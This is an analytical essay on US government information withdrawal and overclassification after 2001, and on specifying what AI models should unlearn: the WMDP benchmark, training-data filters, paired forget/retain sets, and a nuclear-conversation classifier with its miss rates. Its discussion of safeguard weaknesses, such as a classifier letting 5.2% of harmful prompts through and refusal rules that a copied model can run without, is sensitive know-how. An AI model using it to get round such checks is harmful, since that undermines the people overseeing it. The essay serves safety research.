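Until October 2001, government policy encouraged agencies to release a record unless they could foresee harm. That month Attorney General John Ashcroft replaced this policy with a promise that the Justice Department would defend a refusal if it had a "sound legal basis". In March 2002 Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, gave agencies ninety days to review their information on weapons of mass destruction and anything else that someone could misuse to harm Americans. In guidance sent with his memorandum, agencies were asked to weigh the need for protection in each case against the benefits of exchanging scientific and technical information, but were largely left to decide how.

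Agencies used different criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance of April 2002 was fairly specific, covering information that "would clearly aid in planning an assault on a facility", such as construction details and physical weaknesses. The secretary of defense reportedly advised his staff to think about what might help an adversary before they posted anything. A critic replied that this would eliminate nearly all accurate information, because almost anything could help an adversary in some scenario. The critic had a point, since the advice left out whether an adversary could find the same information elsewhere and whether the public needed it.

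No one seems to have published a complete count of what agencies removed. According to reports that the Congressional Research Service collected, the Defense Department took down more than 6,000 documents. The Department of Energy removed environmental impact statements that had alerted communities to possible dangers from nearby nuclear plants. The Transportation Security Administration tried to withdraw published congressional testimony about security problems at the airport in Rochester, New York, but only some sources removed it.

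The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed its whole website in October 2001 and restored much of it over the following months. In 2004 it closed its online document library for another review, then reopened it gradually.

Los Alamos National Laboratory removed a large collection of unclassified technical reports from its public website in 2002. By then, private researchers had copied many of the reports, and those copies survived.

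### RAND's three questions

Officials had removed all this material with little evidence about how much it would help an attacker. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses images for the US government, asked the research institute RAND to find out. RAND's 2004 study, *Mapping the Risks*, covered geospatial information, meaning maps, aerial images and other data about where things are and what they are like. The researchers proposed asking three questions in order:

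1. Would the information help an attacker choose or locate a target, or plan an attack?
2. Could the attacker readily get it elsewhere, for example by looking at the site?
3. Would the security gained by withholding it outweigh the cost to lawful users?

The team searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published geospatial information. It then chose 629 databases that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details and compared their contents with more than 300 non-federal sources.

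| RAND's assessment | Databases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for closer study | 629 | 100% |
| Looked potentially relevant to an attacker at first | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

RAND's estimate fell from 493 to 36. Its mapping specialists made the first estimate before they had discussed the databases with colleagues who studied what attackers need. They could see that a database concerned a power station or a dam, but not whether it would make any difference to an attack. Similarly, if a developer asked biologists to choose a forget set at first reading, they might include many harmless documents.

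One of the 629 was the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of toxic chemicals that industrial sites release, which the law requires the agency to publish. RAND gave it a low rating for usefulness, even though it names dangerous substances and the places that handle them. RAND also found many other sources with the same or better information.

The study has several limits. The ratings were expert judgements, and RAND identified the four databases using only the first two questions, because nobody had a good method for measuring the costs and benefits in the third. RAND also left out what an attacker might learn by combining databases, known as the problem of compilation. The study's low figures are a poor guide to technical reports, which may explain how to do something, because maps mostly show where things are. RAND thought that detailed information for planning an attack was scarce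 in public sources and deserved closer scrutiny.

RAND's results also allow a rough check on the agencies' decisions. The researchers identified 39 geospatial databases that agencies had withdrawn since September 2001. These included all four in the sample that RAND considered both useful and hard to replace, and which therefore most deserved a closer look, but the other 35 rated low or below. The agencies' partial success is uncertain, because passwords prevented the researchers from examining two of the four.

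Moulton (2004), writing for an advocacy group in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, took the study as proof that the removals were "unnecessary and unproductive". The RAND researchers were more cautious. They thought withdrawing the 35 databases might have been prudent just after the attacks, and wanted agencies to reconsider whether to restore public access to at least parts of them.

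### Does withdrawal raise an attacker's costs?

One argument for withdrawal is that it makes an attacker's work harder even when copies survive. A casual reader who finds a dead link may give up, while a determined reader has to learn that the document existed, find a copy and decide whether to trust it.

This delay is most useful for information that soon goes out of date, such as a guard rota, and less useful for a sound physics report, which will be just as accurate in twenty years. The delay also shrinks once somebody republishes a complete copy, because later readers can skip most of the search. The argument is therefore fairly good for facts about how a site currently operates, but weak for a widely copied collection of scientific reports like the one from Los Alamos.

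RAND doubted that withholding maps would prevent many attacks, because an attacker who lacks information about one site can visit it or choose another. It concluded that withholding information would probably make little difference on its own but could support physical protection. This reasoning is persuasive in the case of terrorists with many possible targets, but it applies less well to someone who needs specific technical knowledge that has no substitute.

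### The burden on lawful users, and the signal to everyone else

Critics of withdrawal argue that it mainly hurts people with legitimate reasons to read the material. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) gives examples such as boating and fishing businesses that need accurate charts, emergency planners, and people who live or work near a hazardous site. Such users vastly outnumber attackers, and many have only a passing interest, so they probably give up sooner than attackers would. Some researchers also feared having to pay for commercial replacements, as happened when the government privatised Landsat satellite images in the 1980s and prices rose sharply.

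Withdrawal can also reveal what officials consider important, as the missing physics papers did during the Second World War. The signal is weaker when they remove harmless material too. If the makers of the Harbour biscuit have posted 500 leaflets and take down only the three about its coating, a rival who kept a copy of the website knows which three to read first. If they take down 400, including those three, the rival learns much less, but other bakers lose 397 harmless leaflets.

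Hiding the signal in this way therefore increases the burden on everyone else. Most withdrawals after 2001 seem to have been broad, so the burden was probably the larger problem. The signal could matter more when officials withdraw only a few documents on a narrow technical subject.

### The captured Iraqi documents

Besides withdrawing so much harmless material, the government published some that it should have withheld. In March 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence began posting documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. Members of Congress had pressed for their release, partly because officials had more Arabic documents than they could translate and hoped that outside readers would help.

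Some of the documents described Iraq's past nuclear weapons research in detail. International inspectors complained, and the office closed the site in November after *The New York Times* asked about the documents.

This was a failure of review. Before posting a document, the office needed somebody who could read it and recognise weapons information in it. The office had put the documents online partly because it had too few people to read them. A better label would not have helped, because nobody can label a document correctly without understanding it.

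### One label for every agency

By 2006 the number of labels had grown further. Congress's auditors examined 26 agencies for GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) and found 56 designations, most without common definitions, according to Route Fifty's *GAO hits agency info-sharing policy* (2006). Agencies sometimes used different labels for similar information, or similar labels for different kinds of information. Most had no policy on who could apply a label, no training in how to do it and no regular checks. GAO warned that staff might withhold material they could share or release material they should protect. Knezo describes remedies then under discussion, including letting fewer people apply labels, centralising control and creating an appeals process.

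Executive Order 13556 of 2010 replaced the assortment of labels with a single programme for controlled unclassified information. It put the National Archives in charge, as Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News* recounts. An agency may use the new label only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to protect the information, so an office can no longer invent a category because a document seems worrying. As before, the label alone does not justify refusing a request for a record.

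The programme has no general test of danger. Its coverage depends on many separate laws, including laws on privacy and commercial secrets that are unrelated to weapons. If a worrying technical report falls outside all of them, officials must either find grounds to classify it or leave it unlabelled.

Sixteen years later, the government is still working out how to apply the order. ISOO (2026), the oversight office at the National Archives, issued revised guidance on 2 September. According to Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026), any contract requiring access to controlled information must now include specific instructions for the main contractor on how to mark and safeguard it.

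A rule proposed in June 2026 would give companies that work for civilian agencies duties that have traditionally applied to defence contractors, according to Mayer Brown (2026). But in July the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme. McDermott's *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026) reports that this paused the introduction of outside checks on contractors that handle controlled information.

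## Overclassification: what secrecy costs science and security

Overclassification means keeping information secret when its release would do no harm, or less harm than the secrecy does. It includes keeping information secret after it has stopped needing protection. Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* gives examples from the American armed forces. The Army classified a modern version of the bow and arrow, the Navy classified a report on shark attacks, and the Air Force classified pictures of transport planes with plush lounges for senior officers. The first two look like excessive caution, while the third probably saved the Air Force some embarrassment.

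Complaints about overclassification are old. In 1956 the Secretary of Defense appointed a committee to study classified information, and its report described the problems as "of long standing" (the Federation of American Scientists hosts the report).

### Why officials classify too much

Officials risk far more blame for releasing a damaging secret than for withholding a harmless report, so even those who favour openness tend to choose secrecy when in doubt. AI developers have a similar incentive, because a dangerous answer from a chatbot can make the news, while an unhelpful answer to a student rarely does.

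Poor classification guides create more doubtful cases. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an inspection of nine guides from three agencies, eight of which broke at least one rule. Two did not give a classification level for every item, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew the guide existed. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but it shows how a cautious reader could have to guess.

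The procedure can also favour secrecy. During the Second World War, four agencies advised the US Patent Office on when to order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree before the office could lift it, a process that took two to six months (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place.

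### What insiders estimate and what they count

Much of the evidence on overclassification consists of judgments by people who worked with secrets. The best known comes from a Defense Science Board task force (1970), which concluded that the Pentagon's system needed "major surgery". The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. The task force wanted research and early development to be open, and thought secrecy was most useful for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. The Bucy report made much the same point about know-how six years later.

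The commission that counted 52 markings on unclassified information, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, published *Secrecy* in 1997. The report treated secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent the public cannot see. This argument helps explain why secrecy grows without much opposition, but it does not measure how much secrecy is unnecessary.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) collects figures from agencies every year. infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016) reports ISOO's count of new classification decisions, and Aftergood's *Secrecy Conceals Some Classification Costs* (2009) reports ISOO's estimate of the cost of classification.

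| Figure | Source | How it was produced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials could cut classified technical information by up to 90% | Defense Science Board | Insiders' judgment | No sample of documents |
| Tightly held secrets last about five years | Defense Science Board | Insiders' guess | No record of when rivals learned them |
| 53,425 new decisions to classify in fiscal 2015 | infoDOCKET | Agencies' counts | Does not show how many were wrong |
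| $9.85 billion spent on protecting secrets in 2008 | Aftergood | Agencies' estimates | Leaves out the CIA and the large military intelligence agencies |
| Errors in 34% of 161 classified documents in fiscal 2024 | ISOO | Inspectors' reading | Covers five agencies and consists largely of paperwork errors |

The task force would have reached the 90% figure partly by ending secrecy sooner, so it did not claim that nine out of ten secrets were harmless when officials classified them. Its members knew the subject well, and Teller was not careless about weapons. But they were scientists who had worked under secrecy rules, and they said they had looked at only a few cases in detail.

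The task force's guess about how long secrets last is also uncertain. It advised officials not to rely on keeping vital information secret for more than a year, and noted that Britain and China soon developed hydrogen bombs despite American and Soviet secrecy. But American intelligence missed the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants for 34 years. The task force might have answered that closed societies keep secrets better than open ones.

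The cost figures are a poor measure of overclassification. The Federation of American Scientists explains that they include security clearances, guards and computer security. The government would need some of these even if it classified only what it should. The figures also omit any cost to science, and their coverage has changed over time. infoDOCKET's *NARA Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2014 Annual Report* (2015) attributes a near-doubling in one category of Defense Department spending partly to a wider definition of what to report.

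More recent figures are no easier to interpret. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the drop after 2021 was real or came from different accounting. In its 2024 report, ISOO no longer counts classification decisions, but instead counts the 1,661 officials authorized to make them, some of whom had not made one in more than ten years.

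### Wartime patents

Gross's study provides better evidence of how secrecy affects invention. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25. The orders covered inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor under an order could not disclose the invention or get a patent. On 30 November 1945, the office cancelled almost all the orders.

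A simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading, because officials tended to choose important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore used the mass cancellation, which meant that an invention from 1941 might have been secret for four years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the gap in later citations depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. He also looked at patents that officials had reviewed but left open.

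Longer secrecy reduced later citations, at least for inventors without government research contracts. Secret patents from 1945, which were hidden for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940, relative to comparable open patents. Patents that were reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy, not the review, was responsible. Secrecy had no detectable effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with suppliers. Most of the missing citations were from inventions made in the next few years, and the gap later faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work more than it prevented it.

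Companies were slower to recover. Those with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts.

Gross studied commercial use by searching the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of terms from patents that officials had not reviewed. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

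The study has some important limits:

- Patent examiners' citations appear in the printed record only from February 1947, so it misses earlier follow-on inventions.
- A company that stopped patenting may have continued to invent and kept the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains the pattern, because he would then expect large companies to have reacted more.
- The orders withheld patent rights as well as information, and the results for companies cannot separate the two effects.
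- Du Pont was one company, and others may have sold products that did the same job.

The results also measure the cost of secrecy in general, and much of this secrecy may have been justified, since reviewers seem to have chosen inventions fairly carefully. Gross found signs that the secrecy worked, because new words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended. That shows the information stayed out of print, but not whether foreign spies obtained it.

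### Anthrax and Ebola research

The second study, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010), examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002 tightened control of select agents. The field grew in several ways afterwards. Scientists published more papers each year, more new authors joined, and more organisations worked together.

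But each paper cost much more. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, gives the number of papers per million dollars of research funding, including for *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium used for comparison.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | About 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | About 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | About 1.5 times |

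Research on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the new laws cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the change for *Klebsiella* leaves about a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola. This adjustment is rough, because funding for anthrax and Ebola rose sharply after the 2001 attacks. New money often goes first to buildings, equipment and training, and some of it may have paid for vaccine development that produced few papers. The funding may also explain why so many new researchers joined, and without it the rules might have driven people away.

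The study also provides little evidence about whether secrecy, such as classifying research, would make research slower and more expensive, because the select agent rules left scientists free to publish what they learned. It is better evidence that other security rules can have these effects.

### When secrecy weakens security

Secrecy can make a country less safe by keeping information from people who need it. The 1970 task force thought classification might sometimes be "more effective in withholding information from our friends than from potential enemies". In his letter introducing the 2024 report, ISOO's director listed overclassification among the long-standing problems that put national security at risk.

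Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Shortly before the First World War, the British navy chose what some historians consider an inferior system for aiming its guns, and they blame secrecy for the choice. Others defend it, but the danger exists whenever a small group judges its own work. As examples of openness helping, the task force credited the 1946 release of wartime research with increasing America's lead in microwave electronics and computers, and doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. These examples are plausible, but nobody can observe how the same fields would have done under secrecy.

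If officials classify too much, people may also stop taking the labels seriously. The task force saw frequent leaks by public officials and the press as a sign of "limited respect" for the rules. The Moynihan Commission's *Secrecy* describes one such leak, of a top secret CIA report on the poor state of Russia's nuclear command system. CIA officials confirmed that the published quotations were accurate. The leak helped critics of President Clinton who wanted an expensive missile defence, but someone willing to leak a top secret report for political advantage might also have done so under a stricter system.

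A more convincing argument is that having too many secrets leaves each one less protected. The task force expected much more careful control if the volume of classified material fell to a tenth of its level. ISOO's inspections fit this argument. One agency had a single small team responsible for classified information, controlled unclassified information, contractors' security and physical security. Only one of the agencies ISOO reviewed actively removed people from classified systems when they missed their security training. But these failures may have come from small budgets. Fewer secrets would also help only if agencies kept the same staff to protect them.

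The task force also reported that secret laboratories struggled to recruit the best scientists, and one member feared that weapons research would become mediocre within a decade. Secrecy was probably only part of the reason, because this was during the Vietnam War, when many academics did not want to do any military work.

### Can officials correct their mistakes?

The best defence of broad secrecy is that officials can release a withheld report later but cannot take back a published one. The same argument supports President Reagan's rule for doubtful cases. Officials may also not know how dangerous a report is until a later discovery makes it easier to use. An official who is unsure should therefore wait, even if the report is probably harmless.

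This argument depends on how long the wait lasts. Suppose keeping the name of the Harbour biscuit's wax secret costs other bakers £1 million a year, and releasing it now has a 1% chance of causing £500 million of damage. The expected damage is £5 million, so secrecy is worthwhile if the danger passes and officials release the name within five years. If they take 25 years, secrecy will have cost £25 million to avoid an expected loss of £5 million. If rivals discover the wax after three years, any further secrecy costs money without protecting anything.

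Correcting overclassification can take decades. A member of the public who wants a secret document reviewed can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, normally after the agency has refused twice. According to ISOO, the panel decided 14 appeals in fiscal 2024, closed 44 for other reasons and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 were waiting, a backlog that would take about fifty years to clear if appeals kept arriving and closing at that rate.

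One of the appeals, filed in 2014, concerned documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. Agencies had kept them entirely secret, and the panel released them in full. The panel considered 33 documents across the 14 appeals. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. People choose which documents to appeal, so these proportions don't apply to all secrets, but they suggest that agencies often keep documents secret longer than they need to.

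Corrections can be much quicker when secrecy ends by default. On 30 August 1945, officials met to discuss the wartime patent secrecy orders and gave agencies 90 days to list the inventions that should stay secret. The remaining orders then ended automatically. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were left, mostly on nuclear energy. The end of the war made the decision easier, but the new default also mattered, because agencies now had to act to keep an invention secret.

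Expiry dates work less well if officials can easily renew the secrecy. Since 1951, patent secrecy orders have lasted one year at a time, but 6,149 were in force at the end of 1958, and between 4,100 and 5,100 for most of the next twenty years. Some of these were new orders, so the totals do not prove that agencies renewed old ones without thinking. The 1970 task force wanted technical secrets to expire after one to five years unless somebody presented clear evidence for an extension.

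Software may speed up review. The State Department began testing AI-assisted review of old diplomatic cables in 2022 and had reviewed 450,000 of them by June 2024. Faster review would strengthen the case for withholding doubtful information at first, as long as the software rarely releases something dangerous.

Some losses from secrecy are permanent. Releasing a wartime patent late cannot restore the years in which other inventors might have built on it, or bring back a company that has left the field. The argument for delaying release is therefore strongest for a small set of secrets that could do great harm, with a deadline for justifying their continued secrecy, and much weaker for a large archive that nobody has time to review.

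## Specifying what an AI model should unlearn

AI researchers who study unlearning seldom have anything like a classification guide. They usually start with a collection of documents or test questions.

### The WMDP benchmark

The most widely used collection is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A model that does badly on them probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but even one that does well may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

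Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the experts wrote questions about knowledge close to it. These questions cover precursors (research that comes before the dangerous step), neighbours (less hazardous facts on the same topic) and components (single parts of a weapon that needs several). Li and colleagues sort knowledge by colour: green is ordinary science that a model should keep, red is the real hazard, and yellow is the knowledge in between, which the benchmark tests. They expect a model that loses the yellow knowledge to lose most of the red as well.

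They could check this using 122 biology questions that they had left out of the benchmark because the questions contained sensitive information. A summary with the same title by the Center for AI Safety, which brought the experts together, reports that unlearning the public material also removed the model's knowledge of the withheld questions. This is fairly good evidence that the proxy works, but the same project produced both sets of questions, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles what an attacker would ask.

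At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the project dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with the ITAR and the EAR. The review made the benchmark safer to publish but less precise, because the project was most likely to drop the questions that described a hazard most exactly.

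Unlearning also needs text to work on. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the questions as the forget set, and for computer security they used passages from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method adjusts the model to make a single quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

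The first term falls as the model's internal activity on the forget set moves away from its normal pattern. The second term rises if the model's activity on the retain set changes at all, and α sets the second term's weight. Only the two sets of text in the formula specify which knowledge is dangerous.

Li and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles as the retain set, although they had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing that would have been more informative. The method worked better when the retain set had little in common with the texts to be unlearned, because training on similar texts tended to restore the knowledge that had just been removed. With so general a retain set, the method also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit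 would outweigh the damage.

This compromise was still current in November 2026, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used the WMDP documents as its forget set and Wikitext as its retain set.

Proposals in 2026 would grade biological data in levels, on a finer scale than three colours. A developer could train on the lower levels and keep the higher ones for approved users. But a grade for a whole dataset would not determine which paragraphs of a virology textbook a model should keep. Grading would therefore help more with filtering training data than with unlearning.

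### Filtering with a term list and a classifier

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering biological material from the training data. They chose what to filter using the WMDP biology forget set. A language model extracted key terms from the set's 24,453 documents, and software then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two and needed no further review.

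A second program, a classifier, could then read the documents that failed the term check. The researchers trained it on 198,184 examples, including dangerous-looking papers and ordinary biology papers that experts had labelled. In the final stage of training, which used higher-quality and more specialised text, 9.36% of documents failed the term check. The classifier cleared nearly half of these, leaving 4.96% of all documents to remove. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every document that failed the term check.

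The two-stage version uses keywords much as the Department of Energy's booklet does, while the stricter one treats the keyword list as if it were a guide. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They tested school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of both measures of general knowledge because they overlap too much with WMDP. This kind of filter probably causes most of its unintended loss of knowledge in those two subjects, so the study provides little evidence of how much less useful the model would be to a virologist.

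The target also depends on a chain of choices. Experts chose the questions, which were used to find papers. A language model turned the papers into terms, which were used to select the documents. An error at the start can carry through every later step. The questions are also an imperfect test of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they used subsets that were harder to guess.

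### Separating harmful uses from harmless ones

Several papers from 2026 argue that a collection of dangerous documents is the wrong way to define what a model should unlearn. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) object that the forget and retain sets in WMDP and similar benchmarks are chosen independently. A model could score well after losing a whole concept, because these benchmarks don't test whether it can still use the concept harmlessly. Kale and Harris's benchmark has 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 dual-use concepts, such as computer security and disinformation. Each pair has a harmful use of a concept for the forget set and a harmless use of the same concept for the retain set.

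The harmful examples came from an existing collection of unsafe chatbot answers. A newer model identified the concept in each one and wrote a harmless counterpart of similar length and detail, while two graduate students supervised the work. Pairing the examples is a clear improvement because whoever writes the target must state what the model should keep alongside each thing it should unlearn.

But many of these pairs may differ more in purpose than in knowledge. Someone who knows how to train staff to recognise a fraudulent email also knows much of what is needed to write one. A model that helps with the training but won't write the email behaves better, but it hasn't lost any knowledge, and a dishonest user can ask the harmless version of the question.

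Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses pairs of requests to protect harmless knowledge while changing the model. The method records the model's internal activity on the harmless requests and finds the main directions in which that activity varies. It then multiplies every proposed change to the model by P = I − VVᵀ, where V is a matrix of those directions. This removes the part of the change that would affect those directions, so the model should treat the harmless requests almost exactly as before.

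The guarantee covers only harmless knowledge that resembles the requests someone thought to include. Ronchetti places his pairs at the "boundary" between safe and hazardous work, but acknowledges that the term describes qualitatively how he wrote them and that he didn't measure a distance. The mathematics can maintain a chosen boundary but gives little help in choosing it.

Another problem is that a forget set contains particular sentences, while the developer wants to remove the knowledge they express. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model that had unlearned an answer in English still gave it when asked in Spanish. They therefore define an "unlearning scope", which contains every text that expresses the same knowledge as an example in the forget set, including paraphrases and translations. They also specify how the model should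 respond after unlearning, because some methods make it produce nonsense instead of politely refusing.

The scope is smaller than Yang's forget-closure, which also includes the facts from which a model could work out the answer. Someone still has to decide when two texts express the same knowledge. The full recipe for the Harbour biscuit could be restated a little more vaguely each time, until all that remained was the public fact that the biscuit has a coating. Liao and colleagues make that decision using task-specific criteria, and use a more capable model to write out the reasoning for each example.

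The closest thing to a classification guide is the system in *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026). It sorts a forget set into groups of similar examples and has a language model write a plain-English rule for each group. One rule covers requests for detailed instructions for making hazardous chemical or biological agents. When a user asks a question, the system finds the nearest rules, and a language model decides whether any applies. People can read and check the rules, and delete any that turn out to be wrong.

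These rules determine when the system refuses, but they leave the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without them. They also summarise a forget set that already exists. A developer could instead write the rules first and use them to choose the documents for the forget set.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

Nuclear weapons make the problem harder, because a private company may not be allowed to know exactly what its model should unlearn. Anthropic partly got around this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting, then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a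 classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built from the list to label conversations. The agency could not share its secrets, nor Anthropic its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the other 5.2% of harmful prompts passed as harmless.

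The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. The test therefore measures missed dangers better than false alarms, even though almost all real conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

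When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the deployed classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic thinks it works well but has published no error rates for real conversations.

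The classifier monitors conversations but does not remove knowledge from the model. Its list of signs could still be a useful precedent for a forget set, because it shows that officials can give a usable description of a danger without revealing the secret behind it. But a forbidden fact is harder to describe this way than a suspicious conversation. A series of questions may reveal a user's purpose, whereas a forget set has to contain the knowledge itself or something close to it.

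### A target written like a classification guide

A developer could combine these ideas with the regulators' tests by describing what the model should unlearn in a guide with increasingly specific entries. Each entry would pair something the model should unlearn with the nearest thing it should keep. For example, a company that sells a cookery assistant might agree to remove any knowledge that would let a rival copy the Harbour biscuit.

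| The model should keep | The model should lose | Reason | Entry expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coatings keep biscuits crisp by keeping moisture out | Nothing | Every baker knows this | No expiry needed |
| Confectioners use several plant waxes, which melt at different temperatures | Which wax the Harbour biscuit uses | It would save a rival from testing dozens of waxes | After three years, or when a rival sells a copy |
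| How to coat a biscuit so that it stays crisp for a month | The amount of wax and the temperature that make it last ten years | A rival who knew the wax would still spoil many batches | After three years |
| Why coatings crack | How to repair the fault in a ten-year coating that keeps cracking | It would replace the advice of an experienced Harbour baker | After one year, because the reviewers are unsure |

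The last entry covers practical advice that formal documents often leave out. Developers can also use the pairs to test the finished model, which should answer questions from the left-hand column and fail those from the column next to it. If it fails both sets, the developer has removed too much.

The entries follow the idea behind "required" technology, because they cover only what would take a competent baker from one month to ten years to work out. A developer would have to state what skill level it assumes, since a novice needs far more help than a professional. It could check its choice of entries by asking one group of bakers to copy the biscuit with the model and another to copy it without. If both groups did equally well, removing the knowledge would make the model less useful without protecting anything. For a real weapon, a safe version of that experiment would have to use harmless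 substitute tasks, which might not measure the same skill.

Suppose the training data includes a food-science paper that compares twelve waxes on crackers and finds that one works for four years, but no entry in the guide mentions crackers. The guide should name a reviewer to decide such cases and set a deadline, perhaps 30 days. The reviewer might conclude that the paper would narrow a rival's search from dozens of waxes to one, and cut that result while keeping the rest of the paper. Cutting it is easier for a developer than for a journal editor, because scientists can still read the original.

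The developer would also need to test for compilation. It could give the finished model the port's cargo records, the magazine article about ovens and the handbook of waxes, and ask what the coating contains. If the model works out the answer, removing the name has achieved little. Also deleting shipping records and basic chemistry would be excessive, so the developer might do better to record the gap and watch for people who ask the model to combine such sources.

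Expiry dates suit AI models quite well. Developers replace their models often, so they could review every entry before each major training run and drop any that nobody can still justify. A developer that keeps the original model can also restore lost knowledge much faster than officials usually declassify a report. This makes it more reasonable to remove doubtful material at first, but only if somebody later reviews it.

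### When almost every document is harmless

Even an excellent filter removes mostly harmless documents if hazardous ones are rare. Suppose a training set has 10 million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would remove 950 hazardous documents and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
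| Hazardous | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

In this invented example, the filter removes about 105 harmless documents for every hazardous one. To remove equal numbers of each, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500. The figures are made up, but O'Brien and colleagues note that modern training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, and their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Hazardous documents presumably make up a far smaller share of ordinary web text.

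A filter's false alarms cluster around its subject. The 99,990 harmless documents it removes would include few recipes and many papers on infectious disease. Losing 1% of the harmless documents might not matter if the filter chose them at random, because most facts appear in many places. But when the losses are concentrated, a filter with a low overall error rate could still remove most of what a model might have learned about a small medical field.

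A second check can reduce the number of harmless documents removed. If a second filter had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, removing only the documents flagged by both would take out about 900 hazardous documents and 1,000 harmless ones. But both filters would probably misclassify the same difficult papers. People could review the flagged documents instead, but at five minutes each, the 100,940 documents would take one person nearly five years of full-time work. Working much faster would risk the kind of mistakes that reviewers made at Los Alamos.

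If the 50 missed documents repeat the contents of the 950 the filter caught, the model can still learn much of what the developer wanted to remove. The developer should therefore measure what the finished model knows as well as the share of documents caught.

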